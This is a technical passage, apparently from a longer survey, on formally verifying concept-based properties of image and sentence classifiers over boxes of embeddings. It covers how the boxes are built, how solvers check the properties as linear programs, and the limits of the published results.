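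The photograph of a plane that ResNet18 labels as a ship is a real example of a milder failure. If its embedding lies in a region over which someone has proved a comparison for ship, the proof covers this photograph and its conclusion about the scores is correct. But the check can't catch the mistake, because the mistake happened in the encoder and the check only covers the steps after it.

One way to examine the encoder is to compute the preimage of R. This would also settle whether R contains f_enc(B), since it does exactly when B lies within that preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *PREMAP* that exact computation is infeasible for large networks because it requires splitting the inputs into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

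They approximate the preimage instead, within a chosen box C of inputs. Suppose one condition for belonging to R is h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) is a quantity computed from the network's output. The method finds two linear functions that enclose h everywhere in C:

a · x + b ≤ h(x) ≤ a′ · x + b′

An input is guaranteed to meet the condition if the lower function is at least zero, and to fail it if the upper function is negative. Requiring the lower function to be at least zero for every condition gives an under-approximation, a set that lies entirely inside the preimage. Requiring the same of the upper function gives an over-approximation, which contains every input in C that belongs to the preimage. The method then splits C into smaller pieces and recomputes the bounds, which usually tightens them.

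An under-approximation is the more useful of the two here, because a proof over R would cover every image in the under-approximation. The method can also guarantee that at least a given proportion of C's volume, such as 90%, maps into R. However, volume counts every combination of pixel values equally, so this proportion is not the share of realistic photographs that map into R.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends it to convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet18. In its image experiments, the pixels inside a patch can take any colours, like a sticker on a traffic sign. Allowing changes to the whole image is a larger problem. Mangal and colleagues do not analyse the encoder in this way, and their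 solver results concern only embeddings.

### The embedding gap

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the meaningful inputs a user wants to specify and the vectors a verifier handles. Its smallest example is an input with two values, Yes and No, which a program encodes as 0.0 and 1.0. Restricting the verifier to the exact encoded values takes more computation as the number of options grows, so the common practice is to allow everything from 0 to 1. A proof over that interval covers both Yes and No, but the verifier may also return a counterexample such as 0.97, which corresponds to neither.

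They divide a proof about a program containing a network into three steps.

1. The network has some property as a function on vectors.
2. Any network with that property, combined with the functions that translate inputs into vectors and outputs back, has a property stated in meaningful terms.
3. Any component with the meaningful property makes the whole program behave correctly.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) carry out all three steps for a simulated car. The car drives along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind, and a small network corrects its course using the current and previous readings of a position sensor. They aim to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The proof requires the network to keep its correction within certain limits whenever both readings are within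 3.25 metres of the road's centre.

The program converts each reading p from metres to (p + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so readings from −3.25 to 3.25 become numbers from 0.09375 to 0.90625. The exact set of vectors is therefore a box with known limits, and a proof over this box applies without loss to the original readings in metres. Vehicle, the language Daggitt and colleagues designed for such proofs, lets the user write the property in metres and translates it for the verifier.

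Daggitt and colleagues argue that the second step generally lacks good tools. Network verifiers aren't built to reason about arbitrary translation functions, and a user of a general-purpose proof assistant would have to write out the vector property by hand.

For the running property, the solver's proof over R is the first step, and the reduction theorem supplies part of the second. The rest of the second step is to show that R contains f_enc(B). This was easy for the car because its translation is a one-line formula. It is harder for ResNet18, where the translation is the encoder, which has millions of learned parameters. Even completing the second step would only prove a statement about concept scores.

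Checking images at the pixel level avoids part of this problem, because every vector of valid pixel values is a picture. The same is not true of the inputs to language models. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied classifiers that take sentence embeddings as input, and many vectors in the embedding space correspond to no sentence. Checks on image embeddings have the same problem.

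One of Casadio and colleagues' classifiers detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers drew a tiny cube around the embedding of each of 3,400 such questions and proved that the classifier labels every point correctly in 88.67% of the cubes. They then made 144,500 altered versions of the questions, with changes such as typing errors and reordered words. Only 1.95% of the new embeddings fell inside any of the cubes, so the proofs covered almost none of the altered questions they were meant to cover.

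Casadio and colleagues also use the term embedding gap for cases where an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. They asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and it returned one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the new question's embedding falls inside a verified region for robot questions, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

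## Choosing the region of embeddings

A proof over a region of embeddings applies only to photographs whose embeddings fall inside it, so a region for trucks should contain the embeddings of as many truck photographs as possible and little else. Mangal and colleagues tried four ways to construct such a region, each of which produces one or more boxes from the embeddings of known images.

### Why realistic images have no exact description

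The ideal scope is every image that the classifier could receive in use, which in statistics is called the support of the input distribution. We know that distribution only through samples, such as the 26,000 photographs of RIVAL10, and a sample doesn't determine where the support ends. The photographs are consistent with a support that contains only them, all possible images, or anything in between.

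Choosing among these requires an assumption, such as that the midpoint of two realistic images is also realistic. This is false for pixels, because the average of two truck photographs looks like a double exposure. The assumption is more plausible for embeddings, though unproven, and every box relies on something like it.

One could also train a second network to recognise realistic images and define the scope as the images it accepts. That network would make mistakes, and the solver would have to analyse it too. The set of realistic images also has no sharp boundary, since a photograph can get gradually darker or blurrier until nobody can tell what it shows. Text has the same problem. Casadio and colleagues point out that people can ask whether they are talking to a robot in a nearly unlimited number of ways.

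### Boxes from the extremes of known images

For ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues take a set D of images and record the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate:

l_i = min { f_enc(x)_i : x ∈ D }

u_i = max { f_enc(x)_i : x ∈ D }

The region is the box of all embeddings z with l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i for every i from 1 to 512. Three of their recipes use these formulas and differ only in the choice of D.

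- **All images that the model labels truck.** D includes the images that the model labels truck by mistake.
- **Only the trucks among them.** Mangal and colleagues expect the model to violate at least some specifications when it gets the label wrong, so they leave the mistakes out.
- **Groups of images that share a neuron pattern.** A network may reach the same label in different ways for different images. Using an earlier method for finding such groups, Mangal and colleagues extract conditions on the network's neurons that characterise each group, then draw a separate box around each. This gave 11 boxes for truck and 10 for car.

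Suppose three images labelled truck have the two-dimensional embeddings (0.2, 1.1), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.8). The box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.7 to 1.1 in the second. If the third image is really a car, leaving it out shortens the first side to 0.2–0.5 and doesn't change the second. A single mislabelled image can stretch a box considerably, even though ResNet18 classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly.

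The smaller box can still contain mistakes even if they were left out when it was built. A car that the model mistakes for a truck stays in the region if its embedding is within the limits set by the real trucks. The box may also contain points that the head labels as something other than truck, but these can't violate the running property, which is true wherever the label is not truck.

The group boxes are smaller, but some are too small to be useful. Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes have equal lower and upper limits in every coordinate, so each contains a single point and checking it amounts to testing one image.

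### Boxes from averages and spreads

For CLIP, Mangal and colleagues used a different recipe. They took the RIVAL10 training images that actually show a truck, whatever CLIP calls them, and computed the mean μ_i and the standard deviation σ_i of each embedding coordinate. The limits are

l_i = μ_i − γσ_i

u_i = μ_i + γσ_i

The limits for each coordinate are its mean plus or minus γ standard deviations, and the experiments used γ = 0.25, 1 and 2. For a coordinate with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, these values give limits of 0.375 to 0.425, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.6. One unusual image has little effect on these limits, but it can shift the minimum or maximum a lot.

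Mangal and colleagues intended such a box to contain many embeddings of real images, but the arithmetic suggests that the smaller boxes contain few. Measure how far an embedding lies from the centre, with each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation:

d(z)² = Σ_i ((z_i − μ_i) / σ_i)²

By the definition of the standard deviation, each of the 512 terms averages 1 over the training images, so d² averages 512, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 22.6. The corners of the box are its farthest points from the centre, at a distance of γ × 22.6. For γ = 0.25 this is 5.7, a quarter of the typical distance, so the box excludes nearly all the truck embeddings used to build it, unless a few extreme outliers account for most of the spread. For γ = 1, an embedding at the typical distance is in the box only if it is exactly at a corner.

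The box for γ = 2 extends past the typical distance, but it contains an embedding only if all 512 coordinates are within their limits. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, each would be within its limits for about 95.4% of images, but all 512 would be for only about four images in 100 billion. Real coordinates are correlated, which can raise the share enormously. Finding the actual share requires counting the images in the box, which takes seconds, but Mangal and colleagues don't report a count.

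### Why most of a box is empty

A box drawn from the minimum and maximum values in each embedding dimension contains the embeddings of all the images used to build it, but also a vast amount of space that contains no image embeddings.

A box in 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) corners. At a corner, every coordinate is at its minimum or maximum, so an image there would have every feature of its embedding as weak or as strong as in any known truck. It would reach 512 of the box's 1,024 limits at once. The average training image sets only about half a limit, leaving ties aside, because RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class.

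A box can't represent correlations between coordinates, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the 512 coordinates formed 256 independent pairs, and the two coordinates in each pair were mildly correlated, so that the real embeddings filled half of the pair's rectangle. The real embeddings would then occupy only 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of the box's volume.

The solver also searches this empty space, and Mangal and colleagues write that the violations they found were often due to such noise in the scope.

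A partial remedy is to rotate the box so that its sides follow the data. Casadio and colleagues do this for sentence embeddings. They put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the main directions of the data. They then take the minimum and maximum of each column of XV instead of X. If all the points lie on a diagonal line, the rotated box shrinks to that line. Its limits are still linear in the original coordinates, so Mangal and colleagues' solver could handle them too. However, rotating the box doesn't help with curved relationships.

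Other shapes fit the points more tightly. The convex hull, the smallest convex region around the points, takes too much computation in many dimensions. A zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments, takes less. In a comparison on medical questions, a verifier called CORA proved that the classifier gave the right label throughout 55.73% of the zonotopes, compared with 29.10% of the turned boxes. But Casadio and colleagues note that most leading verifiers don't accept zonotopes, and the best verifier they tried proved the same for 88.41% of the turned boxes. A tighter shape is therefore not always worth using if it requires a weaker verifier.

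### Pictures from the centre of a region

Mangal and colleagues tried to see what their CLIP regions contain by giving the centre μ of each class's region to a CLIP-guided diffusion program, which generates a picture to match a given CLIP embedding. The program is partly random, so each run produces a different picture. The examples they show for car are imperfect but have recognisable car features. They take this as a sign that the regions contain embeddings of realistic images.

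This is weak evidence for the regions as a whole. The centre is the same for γ = 0.25, 1 and 2, and would be the same for γ = 100, so the pictures can't help anyone choose between a small region and an absurdly large one. In 512 dimensions, almost all of a box's volume is far from its centre. Shrinking every side by 1% leaves only 0.6% of the volume.

The pictures are not conclusive about the centre either, because a diffusion model trained to produce realistic pictures may return a passable car even when the target embedding belongs to no real image. Running each generated picture through CLIP's image encoder would show whether its embedding is inside the box. Repeating this with targets near the sides and corners would test the parts of the region where a plausible picture is least likely.

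### How many new examples a region contains

For a box drawn from minimum and maximum values, one can calculate a lower bound on how often a new image from the same source falls inside. If the box is drawn from 2,100 truck images, a new image exceeds the upper limit of a given coordinate only if it has the largest value of all 2,101. Each image is equally likely to have the largest value, so the chance is at most 1 in 2,101, and the same goes for the lower limit. The box has 1,024 limits, so the chance that the new image breaks at least one is at most 1,024/2,101, or 49%. On average over such samples, the box therefore contains a new image at least 51% of the time, however the coordinates are correlated.

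By the same calculation, the group boxes cover new images less well. If the 2,100 images were divided evenly among 11 groups, each box would be based on about 190 images, and a new image from the same group would break about five limits on average. The proof does not cover an image that breaks even one. The calculation also assumes that the new image is statistically similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for photographs from another source. ResNet18 was trained on ImageNet, from which RIVAL10 is drawn, so its embeddings of those images may not be typical.

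Casadio and colleagues' work on sentences is the closest study that measures coverage. For each of 3,400 robot questions, they made six variants by deleting a word, repeating a word, changing the word order, negating a verb, changing its tense, or switching it between singular and plural. They embedded the question and its variants and enclosed the seven points in a rotated box. The classifier takes 30-dimensional embeddings, so these boxes have far fewer dimensions than those for ResNet18 or CLIP.

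For comparison, they also used the tiny cubes described earlier, a set of larger cubes, and a single large box around all the questions, trimmed to exclude sentences of the other class. They measured coverage on new sentences, the 144,500 altered questions mentioned earlier, which were made with 11 kinds of alteration. They then used a verifier called ERAN to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in each region correctly.

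| Regions | Average volume | New sentences contained | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box, trimmed | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50.91% | 0% |
| 3,400 cubes, 0.05 to each side | 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰ | 38.47% | 0% |
| 3,400 boxes around altered questions | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 47.67% | 1.80% |
| 3,400 cubes, 0.005 to each side | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.95% | 88.67% |

Verification is nearly impossible for regions that contain many new sentences and easy only for regions that contain almost none. The boxes around altered questions offer the best compromise. They have about the same volume as the larger cubes but contain more new sentences, so their shape helps as well as their size.

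The table also confirms that a large box can be mostly empty. The 3,400 boxes around altered questions together fill about 6 × 10⁻²¹ percent of the box that encloses the whole dataset, yet they contain nearly half of the new sentences. The trimmed box is about 19 orders of magnitude larger than one of these small boxes, but it contains only three percentage points more of the new sentences than all 3,400 together.

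The figure of 47.67%, or 68,882 sentences, counts the new sentences in every box, including boxes that the verifier could not prove, so the share covered by a proof is lower. A more precise verifier, Marabou, raised the share of proven boxes from 1.80% to 11.69%. When Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifier on the hardest points they could find inside such boxes, it rose to 45.12%. They don't report how many of the new sentences fall in the proven boxes.

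The coverage figure is also generous because the new sentences are alterations of the same 3,400 questions, and six of the 11 kinds of alteration were also used to build the boxes. A question a user writes from scratch could have an embedding much farther away. On the medical questions, boxes built from machine-written variants contained 28.74% of the new sentences, barely more than the 28.49% contained in cubes extending 0.05 to each side.

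Mangal and colleagues grouped similar examples using neuron patterns, but grouping did not solve the problem for sentences. Casadio and colleagues divided the robot questions into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each, but ERAN verified at most 1.33% of these boxes.

Another weakness of building a region from altered examples is that an alteration can change the meaning. Two annotators judged a sample of 50 robot questions that a language model had rephrased. One found that 20% no longer belonged to their original class, and the other found 24%. A specification over a box around such variants would require the classifier to mislabel some of them. The same problem would arise for trucks if a box were built from crops, rotations and darker copies of a photograph, and one crop showed only sky.

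### Drawing the region inside an image generator

Another approach describes images by the settings of a generator that produces them. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applies this to two networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. It follows a 2021 study by Katz, Corso and others that used another type of generator for a similar purpose.

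Parameshwaran and Wang's generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. Its encoder E compresses a greyscale image of 80 by 64 pixels, or 5,120 values, into eight numbers, and its decoder D rebuilds the image from them. The space of these eight numbers is called the latent space. Parameshwaran and Wang draw a region and check it as follows.

1. They group the camera images by how the car should steer, for example with a steering value between 0.1 and 0.4.
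2. They sample points of the latent space that belong to one group and lie within two standard deviations of its mean.
3. They take the convex hull of these points and enlarge it slightly in every direction to allow for unusual cases. Call the result C.
4. They connect the decoder to the steering network F and ask a verifier to prove that the steering value stays in the group's range everywhere in C.

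The combined network is H(z) = F(D(z)), and the property is

∀z ∈ C: 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.4

Using a convex hull is practical here because the space has only eight dimensions. The check covers the whole steering network, whereas Mangal and colleagues exclude the image encoder from theirs. Every point in the region also decodes to a picture, so a person can look at a counterexample and judge whether it resembles a road. On unaltered images, the verifier proved all five properties for both steering networks, each in under a second.

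What this guarantees for the camera depends on the generator. The decoder has only eight inputs, so the pictures it can produce form an extremely thin slice of the space of 5,120 pixel values, and a camera image will almost never be exactly one of them. Parameshwaran and Wang prove that checking H over C is equivalent to checking F over the decoder's pictures, which follows directly from how H is defined. To extend the result to real camera images, they assume that the steering network reacts almost identically to an image and to its reconstruction:

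|F(D(E(x))) − F(x)| ≤ ε

The target for ε is about 1% of the steering value. If the steering values for a camera image and its reconstruction differ by at most ε, and the encoder maps the image into C, then the proof above implies that the steering value for the image is between 0.1 − ε and 0.4 + ε. For ε = 0.004, that is 0.096 to 0.404. This small margin matters for a property such as "never steer left here", because the value could be just above zero for the reconstruction but just below zero for the camera image.

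One can measure ε on known images, but the measured value is not guaranteed to hold for new ones. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road and the autoencoder's training images contained no pedestrians. The autoencoder may reconstruct the image as an empty road. The proof would then cover the steering network's response to an empty road, but not its response to the actual camera image with the pedestrian in it.

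Parameshwaran and Wang also claim that every point of C decodes to a picture that calls for steering in the group's range, because the sampled points do and the decoder is continuous. Continuity doesn't guarantee this. A point between two right-hand bends could decode to a blur or to a different kind of road, and the property would still require the network to steer right. The claim is best read as another assumption about the generator, that it arranges images so that mixtures of right-hand bends are also right-hand bends.

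The region also depends on the pictures used to train the generator. To cover changes in lighting, Parameshwaran and Wang added copies of the pictures with altered brightness, retrained the autoencoder and defined new regions. When brightness ranged from 50% to 150% of the original, the ResNet18 version of the steering network failed two of the five properties.

These assumptions are easier to defend for a single simulated track, with images cropped to show little besides lane markings, than for photographs of trucks. A generator for trucks would probably need far more than eight numbers to reproduce the variety of vehicles, backgrounds and viewing angles in RIVAL10. The verifier would also have to analyse the generator together with all of ResNet18, which Mangal and colleagues avoid by starting from embeddings.

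## Proving or refuting the property with a solver

A solver can search a chosen box of embeddings for a counterexample to the running property, which is a point that the head labels truck but that scores no higher for wheels than for ears. Mangal and colleagues describe such a point with a list of constraints, which they pass to SCIP, an off-the-shelf optimisation program. The property fails over the box if SCIP finds a point that meets every constraint, and holds everywhere in the box if SCIP shows that no such point exists.

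### The constraints

Let w be a ResNet18 embedding and z the same embedding after the alignment map has carried it into CLIP's space. The head computes its class scores as Aw + b, so the score for truck is A_truck · w + b_truck. A counterexample has to meet these constraints:

- l_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i for every i from 1 to 512, which keeps w inside the box.
- A_truck · w + b_truck ≥ A_k · w + b_k for each of the other nine classes k, which makes truck the head's label.
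- z = Mw + d, which applies the alignment map.
- cos(z, v_ears) ≥ cos(z, v_wheels), which is the opposite of wheels > ears.

The label constraints allow ties, although predict(truck) requires truck to be the single highest-scoring class. A proof therefore covers slightly more cases than the property does, and a counterexample at an exact tie would be spurious.

The box, the head and the alignment map are all linear, meaning that they only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add the results. The cosine is not, because it divides by the length of z, which is the square root of a sum of squares. But both sides of the comparison divide by the same length. With p_wheels and p_ears for the concept vectors scaled to length 1,

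(z · p_ears) / ‖z‖ ≥ (z · p_wheels) / ‖z‖ ⇔ z · p_ears ≥ z · p_wheels

Multiplying both sides by ‖z‖ is valid because ‖z‖ is positive except at z = 0, where the cosine is undefined. All the constraints are now linear, so the search is a linear program, which solvers handle reliably with thousands of unknowns. Mangal and colleagues report that none of their specifications took more than a few seconds to check.

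CLIP needs no alignment map, so z is the image embedding. Its label constraints compare the cosines between z and the embeddings of the class captions, and ‖z‖ cancels in the same way.

The cancellation depends on comparing two scores of one embedding. A property with a fixed threshold, such as "the score for wheels is above 0.2", would leave ‖z‖ in the constraint, and the search would no longer be a linear program.

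Some other properties need several linear programs. In the five-class example whose conclusion is predict(truck) ∨ predict(car), a counterexample has the label cat, dog or bird, and each label gives a different set of constraints. One can solve the three cases separately or combine them into one integer linear program by adding unknowns, restricted to 0 and 1, that choose among them. SCIP also accepts integer linear programs, but they can take much longer to solve.

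### The violation measure

A counterexample at which ears beats wheels by a hair is less alarming than one where it wins easily. To measure the difference, Mangal and colleagues add a slack variable ε to the comparison and ask SCIP for the largest possible value:

z · p_ears ≥ z · p_wheels + ε

This maximum is the violation measure. If it is positive or zero, ears scores higher than wheels or ties with it at some point in the box labelled truck, so the property wheels > ears fails. If it is negative, wheels scores higher at every such point and the property holds. If the box contains no point labelled truck, the program has no solution and the property holds because there is nothing to check.

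The sign is meaningful, but the size is harder to interpret, because the cancelled length reappears in ε. At any point z, the largest permitted ε is

ε = ‖z‖ · (cos(z, v_ears) − cos(z, v_wheels))

Doubling z doubles ε but changes neither concept score. ε therefore isn't a difference between cosines, and it can't be compared across models whose embeddings differ in length. It also depends on how similar the two concepts' captions are. Since ε can't exceed ‖z‖ · ‖p_ears − p_wheels‖, it is small whenever the two concept vectors nearly coincide, whatever the model does.

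Dividing ε by ‖z‖ gives the cosine gap at the point SCIP returns, but another point in the box may have a larger gap. To find the largest gap, one can pick a value δ > 0 and check whether any point of the box labelled truck satisfies z · (p_ears − p_wheels) ≥ δ‖z‖. This constraint is nonlinear but convex, so solvers for second-order cone programs can handle it. Repeating the check with different values of δ narrows the range that contains the largest gap.

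### An example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the alignment map changes nothing, so z = w. The head outputs truck if w₁ ≥ w₂. The concept vectors are (1, 0) for wheels and (0.6, 0.8) for ears, both of length 1. Then wheels > ears means

w₁ > 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, or w₁ > 2w₂

and the quantity to maximise is ε = 0.8w₂ − 0.4w₁.

Two truck photographs have the embeddings (2, 0.9) and (3, 1.4), and both satisfy the property. The smallest box around them is [2, 3] × [0.9, 1.4]. Its four corners have these values:

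| Corner | w · wheels | w · ears | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.9), a photograph | 2.00 | 1.92 | −0.08 |
| (3, 1.4), a photograph | 3.00 | 2.92 | −0.08 |
| (3, 0.9) | 3.00 | 2.52 | −0.48 |
| (2, 1.4) | 2.00 | 2.32 | 0.32 |

The head labels all four corners of the box as truck, and the property fails at (2, 1.4), so it fails over the box. No photograph has that embedding, which combines the lower first coordinate of one picture with the higher second coordinate of the other. Dividing the violation of 0.32 by the length of (2, 1.4), about 2.44, gives a cosine gap of 0.13. Doubling the embedding to (4, 2.8) would double the violation to 0.64 but leave the cosine gap at 0.13.

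The box [2, 3] × [0, 0.9] gives the opposite result. Here w₂ is at most 0.9 and w₁ is at least 2, so

0.8w₂ − 0.4w₁ ≤ 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08

and the property holds throughout. The price is that the box leaves out the photograph at (3, 1.4).

That one-line calculation is a complete proof, and it illustrates how a solver can prove a property for infinitely many points at once. It multiplies the box limits by suitable numbers and adds the results to show that ε cannot be positive. For a linear program with 512 coordinates, a solver can supply the multipliers it used, and anyone can check them with ordinary arithmetic.

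The label constraints matter when the box includes embeddings that the head doesn't label truck. In [1, 3] × [0.9, 1.4], the corner (1, 1.4) would give ε = 0.72, but the head doesn't label it truck. The worst point that satisfies the label constraints is (1.4, 1.4), on the boundary of the truck region, where ε = 0.56.

The same geometry explains why the worst counterexamples in 512 dimensions lie where the region contains the least training data. A linear program that maximises the violation reaches its maximum at a vertex of the permitted set, where at least 512 constraints hold with equality. Only nine constraints concern the label, so at least 503 of the 512 coordinates are at a limit of the box. If the box is drawn from the minimum and maximum values of the training images, those images average only about 0.5 coordinates at a limit.

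### What a test on known images already proves

In the example, both photographs satisfy the comparison and the box around them doesn't. A smaller region around the same photographs needs no solver at all. For ResNet18, the difference between the two scores, with ‖z‖ cancelled, is

g(w) = (Mw + d) · (p_wheels − p_ears)

and wheels > ears holds exactly where g(w) > 0. Because M, d and the concept vectors are fixed, this has the form g(w) = a · w + β for some vector a and number β. Suppose the comparison is true at the embeddings w₁, …, w_n of n images, here whole vectors rather than coordinates. Every point in their convex hull is a mixture

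w = λ₁w₁ + … + λ_n w_n

where the weights λ_k are at least zero and add up to 1. Substituting the mixture into g gives

g(w) = λ₁g(w₁) + … + λ_n g(w_n)

The constant β is unchanged in the weighted sum because the weights add up to 1. Each g(w_k) is positive, and g(w) is at least as large as the smallest of them, so g(w) is positive too. A comparison that is true at finitely many embeddings is therefore true throughout their convex hull. In the example, the hull is the line segment between (2, 0.9) and (3, 1.4), and wheels leads by 0.08 at every point on it.

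The running property then also holds on the hull, because a comparison that is true everywhere is true wherever the label is truck. The argument doesn't involve the head, so it would also work with a non-linear one.

It does not extend to every Con_spec property. Suppose the conclusion is "wheels > ears or text > ears". On one image, wheels scores 1 above ears and text scores 2 below ears. On another, wheels scores 2 below ears and text scores 1 above. Both images satisfy the property, but at the midpoint of their embeddings, wheels and text both score 0.5 below ears, so the conclusion is false there.

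The hull lies inside the box and inside every rotated box around the same embeddings, so it contains no more new photographs than any of those boxes. Here it mainly helps interpret a solver's answer. If the comparison holds on every image used to draw a box, any counterexample the solver finds lies outside the hull and is not a mixture of known embeddings. If the comparison fails on one of those images and the model labels that image truck, the property fails over the box, and the solver can only show by how much.

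### CLIP: a counterexample in every box

Mangal and colleagues checked 37 specifications for truck and 32 for car on CLIP, each in three boxes extending 0.25, 1 and 2 standard deviations to either side of the class average. The solver found a counterexample in all 207 checks.

The violation measure was around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and grew to about 6 in the largest. A difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2, so a value of 6 requires an embedding at least 3 units long. The boxes must therefore contain embeddings that CLIP has not yet scaled to length 1, and the size of the measure partly reflects how long those embeddings are.

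A comparison can hold on more than 95% of the training images and still fail close to their average. A quarter of a standard deviation is a small shift in one coordinate, but the solver can shift all 512 at once, each in whichever direction favours ears. Suppose the coordinates varied independently and contributed equally to the difference between two scores. Shifting each by a quarter of a standard deviation would then change the difference by 0.25 × √512, or about 5.7 times its own standard deviation among real truck images. Hardly any truck photograph would be that extreme. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true factor is probably different, but the example shows how a box can fail even if nearly every photograph passes.

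The two published values also indicate a box size small enough for a proof. A weighted average of a point in a small box and a point in a large one lies in a box of intermediate size, so between two box sizes the violation measure is never below the straight line joining its values at those sizes. Below γ = 0.25, the measure must therefore be on or below the line through 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and 6 at γ = 2, which reaches zero near γ = 0.16. A comparison with these values would be provable in any smaller box. The corners of such a box are at most 3.6 standard deviations from its centre, compared with 22.6 for a typical truck embedding, so the proof would cover almost no photographs.

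Mangal and colleagues could not prove the properties for CLIP. They suggest checking a softer comparison that tolerates a small violation. This tolerance would be easier to justify as a cosine gap than as a value of ε, because an ε of 0.3, for example, permits a larger cosine gap for short embeddings than for long ones.

### ResNet18: smaller boxes, smaller violations

For ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues compared the three kinds of box drawn from the extremes of known embeddings. They report the following for truck and car:

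| Images that define the box | Boxes | Violation measure |
|---|---|---|
| All images that the model gives the label | One per class | Highest |
| Only the correctly labelled ones | One per class | Lower for every specification |
| Groups that share a neuron pattern | 11 for truck, 10 for car | Lower overall than in either larger box |

They had expected fewer violations where the model labels the images correctly, and they read the low values in the group boxes as a sign that these boxes capture correct behaviour more precisely. But the correctly labelled images are a subset of all the images with that label, so their box lies inside the larger one and its maximum can't be higher. Leaving out the same number of images at random could also have shrunk the box and lowered the values. To show that correctness matters, one would have to compare the two reductions.

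Each group box satisfied some specifications and violated others, and these sets differed from box to box. Mangal and colleagues suggest that each box represents a different scenario with its own profile of concepts. The three boxes that contain only one embedding had a violation measure of zero for every specification. An unrestricted maximum of ε would be negative at a single point where wheels clearly scores higher than ears, so the zeros suggest that the published measure never goes below zero. If so, it doesn't show by how much a satisfied comparison holds.

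Some of the failures may have been certain before the solver ran, because the selected comparisons hold on more than 95% of the training images but not necessarily all. If a comparison holds on 97% of about 2,100 truck images, it fails on about 60, and any of those that ResNet18 labels truck are inside the larger box. These would be real photographs that violate the property, unlike the artificial points in the corners. Testing the comparison on the images that define each box would separate the two kinds of failure.

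For truck, rectangular > patterned had the lowest violation of any comparison in the larger boxes, while wheels > colored-eyes had a high violation. Mangal and colleagues take this to mean that when the model predicts truck, the first comparison is likely to hold and the second is less likely to. The violation measure doesn't support a claim about likelihood, because it describes only the worst point in the box. A comparison may fail badly in one corner of the box and still hold on every photograph.

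The ranking is also surprising, since wheels are a much better clue to a truck than a rectangular shape is. The distance between the concept vectors may explain it. If CLIP's vectors for rectangular and patterned are close together, the difference between their scores is small everywhere, including where the comparison fails. Dividing each violation by the standard deviation of the same score difference across real truck images would put the specifications on a common scale.

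Mangal and colleagues conclude that formal proofs are feasible for models as large as ResNet and CLIP, though they note that the properties hold only in small regions. Model size has little effect on feasibility, because the linear program contains no part of the encoder and its size doesn't depend on the encoder's parameter count. For CLIP, none of the reported checks produced a proof.

### When the head is not linear

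Many classifiers have a head with several layers and a non-linear function between them, most commonly the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Over a box, a ReLU may switch between these cases, and then a single linear program can no longer represent the head exactly.

A small network in Bollig's lecture notes shows what verifiers do instead. It computes the larger of two numbers:

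N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The larger of the two is never above 1, but suppose a verifier must prove from the formula alone that the output never exceeds 1.2.

The method that takes the least computation passes intervals through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. ReLU(x₂) also lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is always zero. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The bound is loose because it is computed with x₂ = 0 in one term and x₂ = 1 in another.

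Keeping track of the inputs gives a better bound. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) always equals t/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.5. Replacing the first term accordingly gives

N(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + error

which is at most 1.5. This is tighter but still inconclusive.

The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU passes its input through and the output is x₁. If x₁ < x₂, the ReLU returns zero and the output is x₂. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

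This combination of bounds and case splits is called branch and bound. A network with k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ᵏ cases. Casadio and colleagues' classifiers for sentence embeddings, which the verification competition uses as a benchmark, have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They could require 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸, although bounds usually settle many of the neurons without a split. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) note in *Out of the Shadows* that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. For neural networks in general, the problem is undecidable.

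Much of the research is on reducing the number of cases. Koller and colleagues represent the set of inputs and the set of possible outputs with the same underlying variables, so a condition on the output also restricts the input. After each round of computing bounds, they discard the inputs already shown to be safe and repeat the calculation on the rest. In their worked example with two inputs, a single step removes seven eighths of the input region. They also use the shared variables to pick an input that might be a counterexample, and run the network on it.

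A verifier is complete if it always returns a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks. In practice, a complete verifier may need more time than is available, and then it gives no answer.

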